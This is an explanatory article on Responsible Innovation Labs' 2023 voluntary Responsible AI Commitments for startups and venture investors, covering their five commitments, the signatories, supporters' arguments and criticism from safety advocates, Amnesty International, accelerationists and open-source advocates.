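# How founders and venture capitalists received Responsible Innovation Labs' Responsible AI Commitments

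## What did the Commitments ask of startups and investors, and who signed them?

The Voluntary Responsible AI Commitments for Startups and Investors (the Commitments) are five promises about how startups will build and use artificial intelligence, with a shorter pledge for their investors. Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL), a US nonprofit of technology investors and executives, published them on 14 November 2023 with a 15-page how-to guide, the Responsible AI Protocol (the Protocol). About 35 investment firms and 15 companies signed at launch. Signatories presented the Commitments as sensible self-regulation, while several well-known investors mocked them on X as giving in to government.

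A venture capital (VC) firm raises money from institutions such as pension funds, university endowments and foundations, called its limited partners (LPs), and uses it to buy shares in young companies, called its portfolio companies. Before it buys, the firm does due diligence, which means checking the company's accounts, product, legal position and anything else that could make the investment fail. VC firms do not typically control the companies they back, as Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* noted in September 2023, although several of them together may own most of one. LPs are further removed from the companies, since they choose only the firm, which then chooses where to invest.

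Hemant Taneja, who runs the VC firm General Catalyst, founded RIL with Jon Zieger, former general counsel of the payments company Stripe, and Diede van Lamoen, Stripe's former head of international business. General Catalyst was an early investor in Stripe. Zieger described RIL's plans at Stanford University in Stanford eCorner's *What is Responsible Innovation?* (2021). In June 2022, RIL announced a charter and its first cohort of members, with Taneja as chairman (Responsible Innovation Labs, 2022). The charter was about values such as shared prosperity, sustainability and inclusion, according to Impala's *RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION LABS INC*, which includes text from RIL's tax filing. RIL first became more widely known through its work around the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023.

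### From working group to launch

RIL turned to AI that spring. Taneja later said the steering group began its work in April, and by summer a core group of twenty was meeting every week. RIL's *Overview*, a briefing from those months, lists Meta's chief ethicist, a policy analyst from Anthropic, a former US chief technology officer, the founders of several AI startups and three people from General Catalyst. RIL also said OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the effort and were contributing to the draft. The five parts of the eventual text were already in place, from "Commitment to Responsible AI" to "Continual Improvement". RIL was then describing the planned Protocol as a "practical decision guide and accountability mechanism", but what it published in November has little that resembles an accountability mechanism.

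Axios first reported in September that the draft asked VC firms to consider the commitments during due diligence and to encourage their portfolio companies to do the same. Dozens of firms had reportedly signed. A senior US Commerce Department official told Axios that the department had given RIL feedback on its priorities, and called the commitments first steps that could "serve as a bridge to regulation".

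Paolo Confino (2023) gave a second preview in Fortune on 3 October. *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use* reported that the government would enter into a voluntary agreement with VC firms, and that signatories would agree to submit to regular audits of their AI platforms. Neither description fits the final version well. The Commerce Department commented on the text and its secretary helped to launch it, but the signing statements are all for private bodies, and companies audit themselves.

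On 30 October, between that preview and the launch, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on AI. Most of it instructed federal agencies. Among private companies, it placed direct duties only on those developing especially powerful models or acquiring especially powerful computing clusters, which had to make disclosures to the government, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*. Engine, a group that speaks for startups, said in *What's in the AI executive order* that no startup was near the thresholds, but worried that they would catch more companies as computing power improved. The order therefore placed no direct duties on most of RIL's audience. It did not prompt the Commitments either, since their five headings were months older. Biden's successor rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's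 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but this did not change the Commitments' legal status because they rested on no federal authority.

The launch took place in San Francisco on 14 November. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, a former venture capitalist, spoke briefly to the press without taking questions, then joined a closed-door roundtable of investors and startup leaders. In July, seven large AI developers had made voluntary commitments to the White House. Government Technology's *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety Principles with Federal Backing*, a reprint from the San Francisco Chronicle, reports Raimondo's argument that such commitments had to come from the whole industry, not only "from the biggest AI companies."

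### The five commitments

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reprinted the full text soon after the launch. Each commitment is a heading followed by one to three sentences. The text mixes concrete duties with a good deal of general language.

The first commitment, "Secure organizational buy-in", mostly asks the company to agree that safe AI matters and that it will build systems that "put security first". An outsider could check only the promise of internal governance processes, including a forum where a range of stakeholders comment on the impact of new products and look for ways to reduce the risks. RIL let the company decide who attends the forum, how often it meets, and whether anyone has to act on the comments.

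Under "Foster trust through transparency", a company agrees to document how and why it builds or adopts AI systems, including products it buys. It also agrees to disclose "appropriate information". The examples are fairly demanding: the safety evaluations it has run, the limits on a model's use, the model's effect on problems such as bias and discrimination, and the results of adversarial testing. But the audience may be "internal and/or external", and the company may take account of "other important organizational priorities", such as privacy, safety and security. Mowshowitz read this as a promise to release the results of any safety evaluation or adversarial test, and thought it one of the few clauses with real content. That reading is generous, because a startup could satisfy the wording by sharing the results only with its own engineers.

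The third commitment, "Forecast AI risks and benefits", amounts to a risk assessment. The company takes reasonable steps to identify foreseeable risks and benefits, including a new system's limitations and potential harms, and uses the findings to guide product development. It does not have to follow a set format or show the assessment to anyone.

"Audit and test to ensure product safety" is the most specific of the five commitments. A company must regularly test its systems and audit its data and its systems' outputs, checking for problems including harmful bias and discrimination. It must document the results and use adversarial testing such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm. RIL didn't specify how often to test, set a passing standard or require an outside auditor, so a company could comply by having the engineer who built a system audit it once a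 year.

The last commitment, "Make regular and ongoing improvements", is almost impossible to test. The company agrees to apply "appropriate mitigations" and track whether they work, monitor how robust its systems are, and use feedback to adapt its AI strategy to changing norms, technologies "and business objectives". Including business objectives makes a new business plan a legitimate reason to revise the safety strategy.

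The concrete items, particularly the data audit and the red teaming, would still be real work for a small company. They regulate process. None of the five commitments forbids a company from building or releasing any product, and a company that discovers a serious flaw must mitigate it in a way that it considers appropriate.

### What investors promised

Few of the signatories at launch were companies that would do this work themselves. RIL wrote three separate, much less demanding signing statements for everyone else.

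| Who signs | What the signer undertakes |
|---|---|
| Startup or other company | The five commitments |
| VC firm | Reasonable efforts to encourage portfolio companies to make the commitments, to consult the commitments in due diligence on AI startups, and to foster responsible AI practices among portfolio companies |
| LP | Encourages the VC firms in which it invests to make the commitments |
| Supporter | Encourages startups and VC firms to make the commitments |

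The LP and supporter statements are in the present tense ("I encourage"), so signing arguably fulfills them. A VC firm has continuing duties, but they require only "reasonable efforts", which a firm can make without any company changing its conduct. The drafting leaves it unclear whether a VC firm also takes on the five commitments for the AI it uses in its own office. The line introducing them applies to all "signatories", but the VC signing statement mentions only the firm's dealings with startups.

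A hypothetical startup of twelve people sells software that ranks job applicants. It seeks $2 million from a VC firm that has signed the Commitments as an investor, but the startup's founder refuses to sign anything.

The firm's first duty is to make reasonable efforts to consult the Commitments during due diligence. For example, one of its staff might use the fourth commitment to ask whether the startup has checked its rankings for bias against women or older applicants. If the founder says there has been no time, the firm may still invest, because it has consulted the text and no answer would oblige it to reject the startup. Nor does it have to press the startup to sign until it invests, because that duty concerns portfolio companies.

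Once the firm has invested, the other two duties apply. It must make reasonable efforts to encourage the startup to sign and to foster good practice there. Sending the founder the Protocol with an offer of help would probably be enough. If the founder refuses again, the firm may keep its shares and invest again in the next round. A pension fund that had signed as one of the firm's LPs would have no role in any of this. If the founder had signed, the startup would have to audit its data and rankings, including for discrimination, and keep a written record of what it found.

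Mowshowitz also concluded that the firm can invest despite the refusal, and that its promise "does not commit you to much of anything". The firm can also be stricter than its promise, and lawyers at the law firm Lowenstein Sandler predicted that many would be. Their client alert, *AI Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development* (2024), said that investors who had signed would look for agreement with the Commitments in principle, clear forecasts of risk, detailed testing protocols and evidence of governance. The signing statement requires none of these, and the alert also advised readers to seek qualified counsel.

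### The Protocol and enforcement

The Protocol sets out tasks under the same five headings. *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build Responsible AI*, by Ben Sherry in the business magazine Inc., describes them. The forum in the first commitment becomes a recurring meeting of people from every part of the company, called the "Responsible A.I. Key Stakeholder Forum". For the risk assessment, the Protocol lists factors to consider, including a model's reliability, its security weaknesses, its bias and the data behind it. For testing, RIL suggests monitoring systems for errors, keeping humans involved where AI feeds into decisions, and limiting uses beyond the stated purpose.

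The Protocol goes furthest beyond the Commitments on transparency. RIL suggests that a company publish a values statement explaining how it intends to use AI, what could go wrong and what it is doing about those risks. It also suggests publishing a model card, a short document describing how a model is used and which safety evaluations it has undergone, for each new version the company deploys. The hiring startup could base a workable plan on these suggestions, but a signatory that published neither document would not have broken a promise.

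The Commitments contain no enforcement provisions. Signatories do not report to RIL or the government, nobody inspects them, and there is no penalty for breach, not even removal from the list. Bloomberg's launch story, carried by InvestmentNews as *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023), noted that the standards were not binding and left enforcement to the investors and startups themselves. In the same story, Gaurab Bansal, by then RIL's executive director, hoped founders would check that VC firms kept their word "and vice versa". This is partly plausible, since a founder who goes through due diligence knows whether anyone asked about AI risk, and an investor can ask to see a test report. But they learn this in private and have reasons to stay on good terms.

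### Who signed

Taneja's launch announcement, which Mowshowitz also reprinted, gives 21 names as examples. Seventeen are investors:

- Antler, Bain Capital Ventures, Base10 Partners, Felicis, General Atlantic, General Catalyst, Generation Investment Management, Insight Partners, Intel Capital, IVP, Kinnevik, Lux Capital, Mayfield, Radical Ventures, Ribbit Capital, SoftBank Investment Advisers and XYZ Venture Capital.

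Some of these investors are not conventional VC firms. General Atlantic mostly buys into larger, later-stage companies, Intel Capital invests on behalf of the chipmaker Intel, and Kinnevik is a publicly traded Swedish investment company. Three of the remaining signatories are AI companies. Arthur and Credo AI sell tools for monitoring and governing AI systems, so they had a commercial interest in other companies doing more of both. Inflection AI built its own large models and had already joined the White House commitments in July. The last signatory is the Ford Foundation, a philanthropic funder. The LP or supporter statement would fit it best, but Taneja did not specify who had signed in which capacity. Arthur, Credo AI, General Catalyst and Generation all had people in the working group, so some of the first signatories had helped write the commitments.

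Reports differ on how many investors had signed by launch day, but 35 is the better-supported number. InvestmentNews and Axios both gave that figure, and Sherry mentions a published list of 35 VC firms. Taneja wrote of "35+ VC firms, with another 15+ companies", or about 50 signatories in total. The Chronicle's "35 companies and investor groups" looks like the investor figure described less precisely. Venture Daily's newsletter *Top VC Firms Unite to Create Protocol* reported more than 40 VC firms the day after the launch. A few firms may have joined late, or the newsletter may have counted some of the companies as investors.

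By mid-February 2024 the list had grown to over 100 VC funds and others in the technology industry, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Jama Adams also gave more than 100 signatories in *A better way to build*, a later proposal for a conference session by RIL. The "nearly 100 member firms and advisors" in RIL's tax filing, as shown on the Impala page, include supporters of the 2022 charter or of any of RIL's commitments, and the passage was written while RIL was still preparing to launch its AI standards. Khosla Ventures, Bessemer and the company that manages Princeton's endowment all appear there, but that is not evidence that any of them signed the Commitments.

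## Why did signatories support the Commitments, and who thought them too weak?

Taneja made the main political argument for signing in his launch post, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted. He wrote that Silicon Valley had mostly denounced Biden's executive order two weeks earlier, although so far it was largely a set of reporting requirements. He was more worried that later rules might slow innovation and leave American companies uncompetitive. His answer was to stop being "antagonistic towards D.C.", work with elected leaders, and hold investors accountable for what they fund.

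In the same post, he openly described an investor's role as advocating for startups. Axios had reported more bluntly in September that the effort was partly about heading off top-down regulation, which some VCs feared would hurt innovation and therefore their returns.

Taneja offered no evidence that a voluntary text would persuade legislators. If it did, startups and investors who never signed would benefit just as much, because a milder law would apply to everyone. The argument is therefore a better explanation of why General Catalyst organized the effort than of why dozens of other firms joined.

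He also made an argument about competition, saying at a Fortune conference in October that AI would set startups against established companies in a way that earlier technologies had not. Someone close to the project told Confino that RIL had focused on startups so that nobody would write AI regulation in favor of the biggest companies. This is slightly at odds with RIL's own account of the drafting, in which OpenAI and Anthropic contributed.

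### The business case

RIL's staff mostly argued that responsible AI would be good for business. Bansal told Axios at the launch that trust would lead to scale, "particularly in AI", and that it was more efficient to build responsibly from the start. Lauren Wagner, a senior advisor to RIL, told Confino that startups need customers, and customers have to trust the systems they buy. She and Bansal also expected investors to be wary of a startup that couldn't guarantee responsible use.

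Wagner also argued that startups needed help, because large companies have responsible-AI teams and trust and safety teams staffed by people with PhDs, and "early-stage companies don't have that". Bansal agreed that the methods available to large companies weren't practical for small ones.

Two of the investors who signed gave similar reasons. Ganesh Bell, a managing director at Insight Partners, said in the Bloomberg story that InvestmentNews carried that the Commitments brought an extra "level of hygiene" to managing investments, and that his firm had learned the importance of trust by investing in infrastructure and AI companies. Shahin Farshchi, a general partner at Lux Capital, told Axios that his firm wanted people to adopt its companies' AI widely, which required "a sense of comfort". By contrast, he said, the makers of social media had not expected such wide adoption and had not put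 safety first.

If customers do demand assurance, a startup has a reason to test its product whether or not it signs anything. It may not know how to run those tests, and the Protocol could help with that. Signing is less useful, because nobody checks whether signatories do what they promised. An employer considering the hiring software in the earlier example would learn much more from the results of a bias audit than from seeing the startup on RIL's list.

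A joint pledge could do more for investors. A VC firm that asks awkward questions on its own may lose the deal to a rival that doesn't ask them. In September, Axios had described one aim as getting VC firms "swimming in the same direction". Doing so would reduce this risk, but only if most of the firms a founder might approach had signed.

### Was it a step towards regulation?

Signatories did not agree about how the Commitments related to the law. Bell told Venture Daily: "This is not regulation." He described the effort as a way to learn how to govern the technology and to share good practice. In the same newsletter, Farshchi said he expected that "the output of the community will be regulation", of a kind that would both make AI safe and help it advance. (The newsletter also lists Somesh Dash, a general partner at IVP, as one of its experts, but does not quote him.)

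Both can be right, since Bell was describing the document as it stood and Farshchi was describing where he hoped it would lead. RIL's plans were closer to Farshchi's view. One goal in its summer briefing was to "inform and build space for effective, evidence-based regulation", and the group planned to recommend ways to regulate the industry. By the launch, Bansal was telling Axios that RIL was spending more time on Capitol Hill. The Commerce official who called the commitments a possible "bridge to regulation" evidently had the same idea.

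Taneja's argument is also consistent with this, because he objected only to regulation that slows innovation. RIL seems to have wanted to help write the rules. Bell's assurance was therefore accurate, but it would not have comforted an investor worried about what the Commitments might become.

Farshchi signed because, in his view, investors need to know where the government stands before they commit large sums. He compared them to Henry Ford, who would have wanted to know whether people could drive Model Ts on public roads before he invested in factories. His concern is reasonable, but the Commitments do little to address it. The Commerce Department had told RIL about its priorities without promising anything, and a startup that follows the text gets no legal protection.

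Raimondo supported the Commitments because they would reach more companies. Neither the executive order's direct duties nor the White House commitments applied to most startups, and GovTech quotes her as wanting safety commitments "throughout the ecosystem". In a written statement, she called this an "all-hands-on-deck approach" to using AI for good while protecting people from its risks, and praised the private sector's leadership.

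The Commitments required little work from the administration, because RIL drafted them and Congress did not have to legislate. But reaching thousands of startups depended on how hard the VC firms tried to pass the Commitments on.

### Who praised the Commitments without a stake in them?

Hardly anyone said on the record that the Commitments were too weak. Nearly all the recorded praise comes from signatories, RIL's own people and officials from the department that had commented on the draft. The launch reports by Axios, InvestmentNews, Venture Daily and the Chronicle quote nobody who was then running a startup, although startups were supposed to do most of the work the Commitments called for.

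Some founders supported the effort as members of RIL's working group, including Navrina Singh of Credo AI, John Dickerson of Arthur, Kevin Guo of Hive and Munjal Shah of Hippocratic AI. But they had helped to write the text, and Singh and Dickerson also had tools to sell. *AI's threat to humanity?*, from the investor newsletter Sourcery, reported that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also signed and described his views as "Conservative, wants safety". Hoffman had also co-founded Inflection AI, another signatory.

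The clearest exception is Nathan Labenz of the AI video company Waymark, who had neither signed nor been asked to sign. In *AI Discourse Deranged*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he called the Commitments "basically just common sense". Lowenstein Sandler's client alert also credited them, in its title, with encouraging responsible development, but a law firm can expect work from clients who want to comply. PYMNTS, a business news site, described the reception among AI startups as divided, yet the only outsiders it quoted on the Commitments were critics.

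The claim that startups wanted this kind of help rests mainly on the word of the people offering it. This doesn't show that most founders were opposed. About fifteen companies signed at launch, and other founders who approved had good reason to stay quiet. *Responsible Innovation Lab*, an article in the AI newsletter Ben's Bites, reported that Taneja and the firms on the list were "getting roasted left and right".

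### Critics who wanted more

Mowshowitz judged the Commitments as someone worried that advanced AI could kill everyone. He began with "Great idea. But is it real?" and concluded that most of the text was "corporate-responsibility-speak", except for the promises to assess risks, audit systems, use adversarial testing and release the results.

He then asked whether this was enough for a company like OpenAI, Google or Inflection AI, and answered "hell no". He was unsure what the statement would achieve, beyond good publicity, for companies that aren't building the most powerful models, because doing harm is already bad for business. He still advised those companies to "go for it" until something better came along, because he found the text somewhat more real than many similar statements. His endorsement was lukewarm, but he had no evident reason to flatter RIL.

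The wording supports him on the investor pledge, in which firms promise only reasonable efforts. It also mostly supports him on testing, where companies say they "will" test regularly and "will" use adversarial testing, without the softer language RIL gave investors. But the testing is "based on forecasted risks and benefits", and the company makes the forecast, so a company that foresees few risks can justify running few tests.

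From his generous reading of the disclosure clause, he also inferred that a company that must disclose its safety evaluations reveals when it has not done any. But disclosure may be internal, so an outsider who hears nothing cannot tell whether the company ran no tests or kept the results private.

His verdict on frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, is well supported. RIL named only two societal harms, bias and discrimination, and set no level of danger at which a developer must stop training a model or hold back its release. The White House commitments that Inflection AI had joined in July were also voluntary, but they included testing by outside experts and protecting the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of unreleased models. RIL's text doesn't specifically require either. These omissions are easier to defend because RIL was writing for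 early-stage startups, but Inflection AI's signature is not evidence that its most powerful models were safe.

Mowshowitz's point about ordinary companies is weaker. Harming customers is bad for business, but much of the harm falls on other people. If the hiring software unfairly ranks older applicants lower, the applicants suffer, and the employer who pays for the software may never notice. A promise to audit for discrimination could therefore give the startup a reason to look for a problem its customers would not report.

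He suggested that a company could instead commit to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy or something similar. Such a policy sets out in advance which safety measures a developer needs before it trains or releases models with particular dangerous abilities. This would be a much stricter promise for Inflection AI, but it would do little for a twelve-person startup that ranks job applicants, because Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, not biased rankings.

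Human rights groups applied a different standard a month after the launch. Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023), written with the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, examined the ten largest VC funds that had invested in generative AI and two accelerators, which run programs for very young companies. It scored each one out of 16 for its public commitments, policies, checks before investing and support for portfolio companies afterwards. Half the questions were about whether the firm explicitly mentioned human rights, a phrase that does not appear in RIL's text.

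Nine of the twelve scored zero. The other three were the accelerator Techstars with 12, Insight Partners with 8, and General Catalyst with 6. Amnesty International noted that General Catalyst and Insight had signed the Commitments, and inferred that both should be developing new policies of their own. It is ambiguous whether a VC firm takes on the five commitments itself, and Amnesty took the stricter view that it does.

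The scores are a rough guide. None of the twelve firms replied to the researchers' letters, so a firm that checked carefully but published nothing about it would have scored zero. The scores also don't show that signing improved anyone's behavior, since the two signatories may have signed because they were already more interested in the subject than their rivals.

Amnesty's recommendations for investors went much further than the Commitments. It wanted VC firms to put a commitment to human rights in the term sheet, the document that outlines the conditions of an investment. Firms would also publish their due diligence findings, require annual public reports from portfolio companies, and sell their shares if a company could not prevent or reduce serious harm. Amnesty wanted firms to require proof that a company had audited its generative AI product for bias before they invested. Under that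 rule, if the hiring startup used generative AI, it would not get the $2 million without an audit.

VC firms rarely control the companies they back, so they can fairly object to being asked to police a company for years. But they can still set conditions in the term sheet, because an investor has the most leverage just before it hands over the money. Competition between funds is a bigger obstacle to such conditions. Amnesty identified only two of the ten large funds as signatories, even though RIL was asking for far less than Amnesty, so a founder who disliked Amnesty's conditions could have gone to one of the other eight.

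## Why did accelerationist investors and open-source advocates attack the Commitments?

Most of the criticism on X came from people who thought the Commitments went too far. Government Technology reported that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the VC firm Andreessen Horowitz, reposted the announcement with the words "Absolutely not". He gave no reasons in the repost, though he had already published his long *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in praise of technology.

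Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, gave a slightly fuller explanation in a post that Nathan Labenz read aloud on The Cognitive Revolution. Srinivasan said he liked Taneja and many of the others involved but rejected their "philosophy of capitulation". He promised to fight "government control over compute", the processing power used to train and run AI. None of the five commitments is about compute, but part of Biden's executive order was, so Srinivasan seems to have treated the two documents as one policy.

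The head of a Web3 company (one building internet services on blockchains) joked that the signatories were a "very helpful list to not accept money from", according to PYMNTS (2023), and Ben's Bites reported much the same joke. PYMNTS also said some people in AI had pulled out of scheduled meetings with VCs, on the grounds that such statements "endanger open-source AI research and contribute to regulatory capture". It didn't name or count these people, or say whom they had been due to meet. The quoted reason reads as if it came from a single message. At least one meeting was probably cancelled, but this isn't evidence that any signatory lost a deal.

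Labenz named three more critics: Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky and the former drug company executive Martin Shkreli. He quoted none of them and paraphrased only Sinofsky, who had asked people to imagine such commitments prevailing when databases were invented. Casado's later opposition to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that failed in 2024, makes his general position clearer. *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) describes him as a "particularly forceful voice" against the bill.

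### How hostile was the reaction?

Nobody systematically counted the posts about the Commitments. PYMNTS called the reception "divided", while Labenz said the reaction had "broadly been pretty hostile". Labenz was defending the Commitments, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate their unpopularity, but he was describing what he happened to see on X. The posts that people noticed there were probably mostly hostile, but they are a poor guide to opinion among investors, since the list of signatories kept growing for months.

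Investors also had a commercial reason to take sides in public. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) pointed out that VCs' statements about their values are always partly marketing to founders. A founder who resents being told to audit a product may prefer a firm whose partner has mocked the idea. Signatories could likewise hope to attract founders who favor such audits.

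Axios attributed the pushback to the "pro-development crowd" and described a wider movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Its followers want to develop AI fast and accuse their opponents of denying humanity the benefits of AI. Some investors also see AI-specific regulation as an extension of censorship.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, objected on different grounds. He defends open-source AI, which in this debate means models whose weights anyone can download, run and change. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published before the launch, he argued that broad access lets more people find and counter threats, as it has in cybersecurity. Howard shares the accelerationists' dislike of slowing AI down, and in a thread quoted by Willison (2026), he said that even AI self-improvement should be opened up and democratized. But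 he does not oppose all rules, since he also supported regulating high-risk uses of AI and requiring disclosure to the people who use models.

### Would the Commitments lead to regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture is the bending of rules to serve the firms they govern. Critics of AI regulation who use the term usually mean that large companies welcome strict rules because they can afford the lawyers and auditors and their smaller rivals can't. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, made this argument about AI rules in general. He warned that lobbying by the largest firms could tilt the rules against the many companies that build on free open-source models instead of paying Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, the Sun Journal reported.

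Several steps separate RIL's voluntary text from that outcome, and Erik Torenberg, Labenz's co-host, came closest to describing them. He said critics feared a "Trojan horse" that would lead to a governing body with first the credibility and then the legal power to decide who may innovate. He added that Andreessen likes to imagine a 1990s in which people had to register with such a body before starting a website. Torenberg also mentioned "Baptists and bootleggers", economists' phrase for an alliance between people who want a rule on moral grounds and people who profit from it.

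The critics fear that startups and investors will adopt RIL's practices until they become normal in the industry, and that the government will then turn them into an official standard. A law would later make that standard compulsory, perhaps by requiring a license to release a model, and small companies and open-source developers couldn't afford to comply.

The practices could quite plausibly become normal, and RIL wanted them to. In Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023), Bansal said the aim was to make responsibility part of the "operational norms of company-building". Lowenstein Sandler thought self-regulatory measures like this one might end up "fundamentally shaping" industry norms, and that signatories could push other companies to follow. A startup might then need a risk assessment to raise money, even if it hadn't signed.

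The move from norm to official standard also has some support, because the administration wanted voluntary promises to lead to government action. The Commerce official's "bridge to regulation" remark to Axios in September was consistent with two earlier White House documents. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published two weeks before the remark, called the large developers' promises an "important bridge to government action". *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), from July, was blunter, calling those commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". A founder who read these documents had good reason to think that officials regarded self-regulation as temporary, and at least one signatory, Farshchi, hoped it would be.

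But wanting AI regulation doesn't mean wanting to enact RIL's text. The two White House documents were about much larger companies, and the Commerce official did not say what the bridge would lead to. Two weeks after the launch, RIL's chief operating officer, Jama Adams, was on a webinar panel with the chair of a US committee on AI standards. The slides, Silicon Catalyst's *Welcome to our AI Wonderland* (2023), describe standards as voluntary but also as a way to "inform emerging legal and regulatory considerations". Voluntary practice can therefore lead to law, but sharing a panel is hardly evidence that the Commitments did.

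The final step in the critics' argument, a law that small companies can't afford to comply with, has the least evidence. The Commitments have no legal force and contain no license, regulator or compulsory outside audit. Legislators would have had to add nearly all the expensive parts of the law that critics feared, and they could have done that without RIL. The United States had no federal licensing law for AI models when the Biden administration left office in January 2025.

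The critics had better evidence about who was involved. Besides Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, Responsible Innovation Labs' summer briefing lists an executive from the software company Salesforce. Large companies therefore had a chance to shape the text in their own interest, but if they tried, they gained little. The working group also included the chief scientist of MosaicML, which released open models, and Meta was the best-known large company doing the same. A law that severely harmed startups would also hurt the VC firms involved, unless their existing holdings were large enough to benefit.

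*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines capture more broadly, as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. By that definition, RIL hadn't captured anything in November 2023, because there was no policy outcome. The researchers interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions early in 2024, and most of them worried that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. One example they gave was limiting regulation to self-regulation.

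This is close to the aim of heading off top-down rules, which Axios had reported in September. If the Commitments carried a risk of capture, the better-documented risk is that they would help investors argue that no law was needed. The interviews were about AI policy in general, and none of the experts then worked for a company developing general-purpose models, so the experts may have been more inclined than most to suspect industry. Wei and colleagues also doubted the sincerity of some companies' accusations of capture, citing Andreessen and his firm among others. A self-interested accusation can still be true, but these doubts are a fair reason to check the accusations carefully.

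### Can anyone "ensure" that a model is safe?

Howard objected to the fourth commitment. According to PYMNTS, he wrote that it was "literally impossible to *ensure* safety of a general purpose model" and that trying to do so would probably reduce safety.

He explained the first claim more fully the following April, in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024). He argued that a general-purpose model is like a word processor or a web browser, in that its creator can't guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. A model that can write a convincing email from a bank to its customers can also write one for a fraudster. The text may be identical, and the harm depends on who sends it, so testing the model more thoroughly doesn't remove the problem.

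The second claim follows from his view of openness. A developer who must guarantee safety will be tempted to keep the weights private and control every use. Fewer outsiders can then look for flaws, and a few companies end up with most of the power.

Howard's reading of the Commitments depends heavily on the word "ensure" in the heading "Audit and test to ensure product safety". The text under that heading requires testing, record-keeping and red teaming but doesn't promise a result, so a company that tests properly and still misses a dangerous flaw has kept the commitment. RIL could have answered Howard by changing "ensure" to "improve".

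RIL's slides in the Silicon Catalyst webinar on 29 November still had the original heading, and listed the headings without the text beneath them. Many readers probably saw only the headings. An investor who remembered only the original heading might ask a startup for a guarantee that no honest developer of a general model could give, and might turn down open-source developers first, since they have the least control over what happens to their models after release.

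The heading also refers to products, while Howard was talking about models. Most startups sell something narrower than a general model. Labenz's company, Waymark, uses a language model to write scripts for customers' videos, and he thought the worst likely result was a hostile, toxic or racist script. A company can test for that fairly thoroughly, even if it can't rule it out. Howard's point applies much more strongly to signatories like Inflection AI, which built general models.

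The argument is even stronger against legislation. His April essay was about SB 1047, which would have put legal duties on model developers, and he proposed holding people accountable for harmful use instead. RIL's commitments were voluntary, so a developer who couldn't ensure safety faced no penalty.

### Can investors judge an AI audit?

In many of the responses PYMNTS saw, people complained that VCs were ill-equipped to audit AI models. Analytics India Magazine's *Why are VCs Getting Generative AI Wrong?* similarly called VCs "as new to generative AI as consumers" and so perhaps not the best judges of the technology. Its evidence was mostly that investment firms had published confusing and conflicting figures on AI spending. This is a reason to distrust their market forecasts, but it doesn't tell us much about whether they can check a product for bias.

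Companies that sign the Commitments audit themselves, so the objection is also wrong about who does the work. VC firms already rely on outside specialists for patents, accounts and drug trials, and can hire specialists for AI too.

Still, an investor who asks about an audit has to judge the answer. Suppose the startup that ranks job applicants produces an audit showing no bias against older people, but everyone in its test data was under 40. A specialist would spot this quickly, but a VC partner working through a list of questions might simply note that the startup had done an audit, leaving the firm more confident than it should be. RIL did not require investors to get expert help, so this part of the objection stands.

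PYMNTS also reported complaints that much of the language was about risk to venture capital firms and their limited partners rather than about helping the wider industry, but it didn't quote that language. The five commitments are about how companies build and test AI, so the complaint doesn't describe them well.

### Did the language concede too much?

Some critics opposed any concession, whatever the Commitments said. Torenberg, who liked Taneja and supported self-regulation himself, explained their reasoning on The Cognitive Revolution. They believed that social media founders had been apologetic and reasonable during the previous decade, while their opponents had not. In their view, the companies lost the moral argument and then gave way to regulators on censorship, so AI companies should avoid "conceding even an inch".

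Torenberg also thought people notice the harm a technology does more easily than the harm it prevents. A death caused by a self-driving car is news, but nobody can identify the person who is alive because the car braked in time. Someone who talks about "responsible" self-driving cars without constantly repeating how many lives they could save may help people who want them banned. He said accelerationists did not want Taneja speaking for the industry because he seemed "too European" and too negative about technology. Ben's Bites likewise criticized the Commitments for a "general lack of tech-optimism" and for vague definitions.

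Taneja's launch post doesn't fit this description very well. He wrote that he strongly believed in AI's power to change the world for the better, and the third commitment covers benefits as well as risks. Torenberg's argument from social media is also incomplete, because he didn't show that more defiant companies would have done better. Defiant companies might have faced stricter laws sooner.

Labenz rejected the idea that the industry was in a war, saying it was "only a war if everybody involved thinks it's a war". He said a self-driving car company would be out of business almost at once if it responded to a fatal crash by announcing that some people were going to die and that it had no standards. He also disliked Sinofsky's comparison of AI with databases, because a database is inert and AI systems were beginning to plan, reason and use tools.

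### How Taneja and Labenz answered the critics

Taneja replied on 15 November, the day after the launch. PYMNTS reported four main points:

- He stressed the importance of preserving open-source AI, for competitiveness and for its security benefits.
- He wanted to keep the best technology out of "the wrong anti-democratic hands" without overreacting and restricting American companies.
- He acknowledged the worry about regulatory capture and promised "better feedback cycles", so that government would hear from founders at every stage and not only from rich companies with offices in Washington.
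- He wanted to avoid bad or excessive regulation, such as some proposals in the EU, and said internal governance was quite different from regulation.

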